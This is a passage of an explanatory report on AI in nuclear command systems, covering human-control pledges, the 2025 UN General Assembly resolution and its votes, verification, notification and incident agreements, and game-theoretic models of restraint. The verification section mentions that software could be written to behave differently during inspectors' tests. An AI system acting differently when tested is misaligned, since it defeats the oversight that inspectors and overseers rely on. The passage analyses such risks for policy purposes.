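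Purple's moves followed a script and became more aggressive whatever the players did. The game therefore measured what players chose, but could not show whether probing would have frightened a real opponent or taught Green anything useful. No group faced a rival without AI, or one whose AI was known to be much better or worse. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and call for more players, including more from outside the United States.

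### Pledges of human control

McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he proposed the American pledge at the White House in 2021, defence officials found the idea odd. He said it entered the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because they had more pressing concerns. France and Britain made similar commitments in 2022. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a shorter commitment.

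| Statement | Exact wording |
|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | "human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" |
| France and Britain, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| China and the United States, 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, considers the 2024 statement a success because both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. But he told ChinaTalk, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." Russia, India and Pakistan have since endorsed human control in their own words. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it can't easily make promises about how it controls them.

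Countries without nuclear weapons have pressed for firmer commitments. Mexico led the drafting of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

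According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted for the resolution, 9 voted against it and 44 abstained. The nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

These votes show that the governments would rather make their own promises than answer to a UN body for them, not that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. The resolution approvingly cites the American, British and French positions, yet all three countries voted against it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote to a wider reluctance to accept global rules on AI.

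Even some sympathetic countries had doubts. In a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland said it voted in favour but thought the text neglected what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted the text to better balance AI's risks and benefits. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over nuclear states that rejected it anyway.

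The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026 and asked nuclear states to report voluntarily to relevant forums. One possible forum is the review process of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members include the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States, Britain and France submitted their shared principles there in July 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) discusses AI in the treaty's 2026 review cycle.

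On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons, also called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that conference, according to an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

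McGuire expects AI to spread through early warning and detection, and he calls it "profoundly wrong" to think that a human in the loop means a nuclear command system without AI. He wants the initial decision to use nuclear weapons to stay with the president. Once a nuclear war has begun, he thinks AI may make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use.

Vaddi describes another gap, in which a president might approve a general plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region would then find and attack the targets. A person would have made the decision to attack without anyone approving each strike. The United States has no nuclear weapons that work this way, though Vaddi can imagine people seeing a use for them in 30 years. He thinks Congress's demand for "positive human actions" goes further than the other pledges because it might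 require a person to decide at each level of command.

None of the pledges specifies how much time or information the person must have, or how often that person must be able to catch a mistake, so a country could truthfully say it had a human in the loop even if that person missed most false alarms. With the hypothetical detector used earlier, launching on every false alarm carried an 8.6% risk of accidental war over a 30-day crisis. An officer who catches 90% of false alarms cuts the risk to 0.9%, while one who trusts the machine and catches only 20% cuts it to 7%.

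### Can anyone verify software?

Horowitz points out that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. An uncrewed submarine looks the same whether a person or its software sets its course. Governments can count missile silos from space because silos take years to build and stay where they are, but an engineer can change a program in minutes.

Inspectors could test the software on agreed examples, but its owner might have written it to behave differently during tests. They could read the code, but they would then learn its weaknesses and still need to confirm that the military used the same version afterwards. The equipment around the software may be easier to inspect. For example, inspectors could check that a launch circuit has no connection to the warning computers and that a person has to close a switch, although this would not rule out a second circuit elsewhere.

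Imperfect inspections can still make restraint possible. In the adoption game, two intermediate states both adopted risky AI when each thought the other was 60% likely to be insecure. Suppose inspectors sometimes miss a forbidden system but never report one that doesn't exist. If they find 30% of such systems, a clean report lowers the estimate from 60% to 51%, and the states still adopt. If they find 40%, the estimate falls to 47%, and mutual restraint becomes possible. Both states adopting would remain an equilibrium, so each would also have to expect restraint from the other. Once inspection has changed their beliefs about what kind of state they face, a pledge can help create that expectation.

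### Notifications and incident agreements

Confidence-building measures are steps to reduce the risk of an unintended war. They are usually less formal than arms control. Horowitz lists information sharing, inspections, rules for military operations, and limits on readiness. Sixty countries have endorsed one such measure for AI, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sets out shared norms.

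A country that notifies a rival of a test, exercise or deployment in advance changes the rival's beliefs about what a movement means. In the earlier example of Russian launchers leaving their bases, a Western program estimated a 25% chance of attack. Suppose Russia agrees to give notice and does so for 90% of peaceful movements, but would also send a false notice before a real attack half the time. A movement with notice then implies about a 16% chance of attack, just below the 17% threshold for striking first, while a movement without notice implies a chance of more than 60%. The system makes most movements less alarming, but forgetting to give notice of a peaceful one becomes much more dangerous.

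Horowitz also proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Countries would share information about autonomous systems they deployed, so that a collision or stray drone would look less like an attack. Countries would find it hard to prove afterwards that a software error was an accident, so a record of earlier exchanges could help. He expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

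CSIS suggests that arms control should also cover attacks on a rival's decision and data-processing systems. Some players in its war game feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI working from old information and giving worse advice. Both sides would still be able to carry out such attacks if a rule banned them, but each might be less likely to assume that a failed sensor was the start of a nuclear attack.

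### The mixed effects of shared testing

Countries could also share methods for testing AI, or data on false alarms such as the one caused by reflected sunlight in 1983. This would change payoffs by making accidents less likely. Horowitz takes as his model the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon without making the weapon more powerful. He accepts that nobody yet knows how to make AI safer without also making it more powerful, because a more reliable program is usually more effective too. The United States may be especially reluctant to help China in this way.

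Making AI safer can also encourage countries to use more of it. In the adoption game, suppose shared testing lowers the danger, *r*, from 2 to 0.5. Two insecure states would have adopted anyway, and their payoffs rise from −3 to −1.5. But two secure states, which would both have refrained and got 0, now both adopt and get −1.5. Shared testing therefore helps most with systems that countries have already decided to use.

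| Measure | Payoffs | Beliefs about hidden facts | Expectations of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control | Only if breaking it is costly | Little change | Can favour mutual restraint |
| Notification | No direct change | Shows what a movement probably means | Makes routine activity more predictable |
| Incident agreement | Little change | Helps separate accidents from attacks | Makes a calm response more likely |
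| Limits on attacking warning systems | Only if breaking them is costly | Little change | Makes such attacks seem less likely |
| Shared testing | Makes accidents less likely | Shows how well the technology works | May lead states to expect more adoption |
| Inspection | Only if others punish violations | Shows what a rival has built | Can make promises more believable |

Insecure states are the hardest to influence, because in the adoption game they adopt regardless of what they expect their rival to do. An expected penalty of more than 1 for breaking an agreement would change their choice. If inspectors caught one violation in three, the actual penalty would have to be more than 3. Two insecure states should be willing to accept this, since each would get 0 under the agreement instead of −3. But an insecure state facing a secure one gets 1 by adopting alone, so it would lose by signing.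 Horowitz likewise expects countries that doubt their second-strike capability to be less willing to promise human control of launches.
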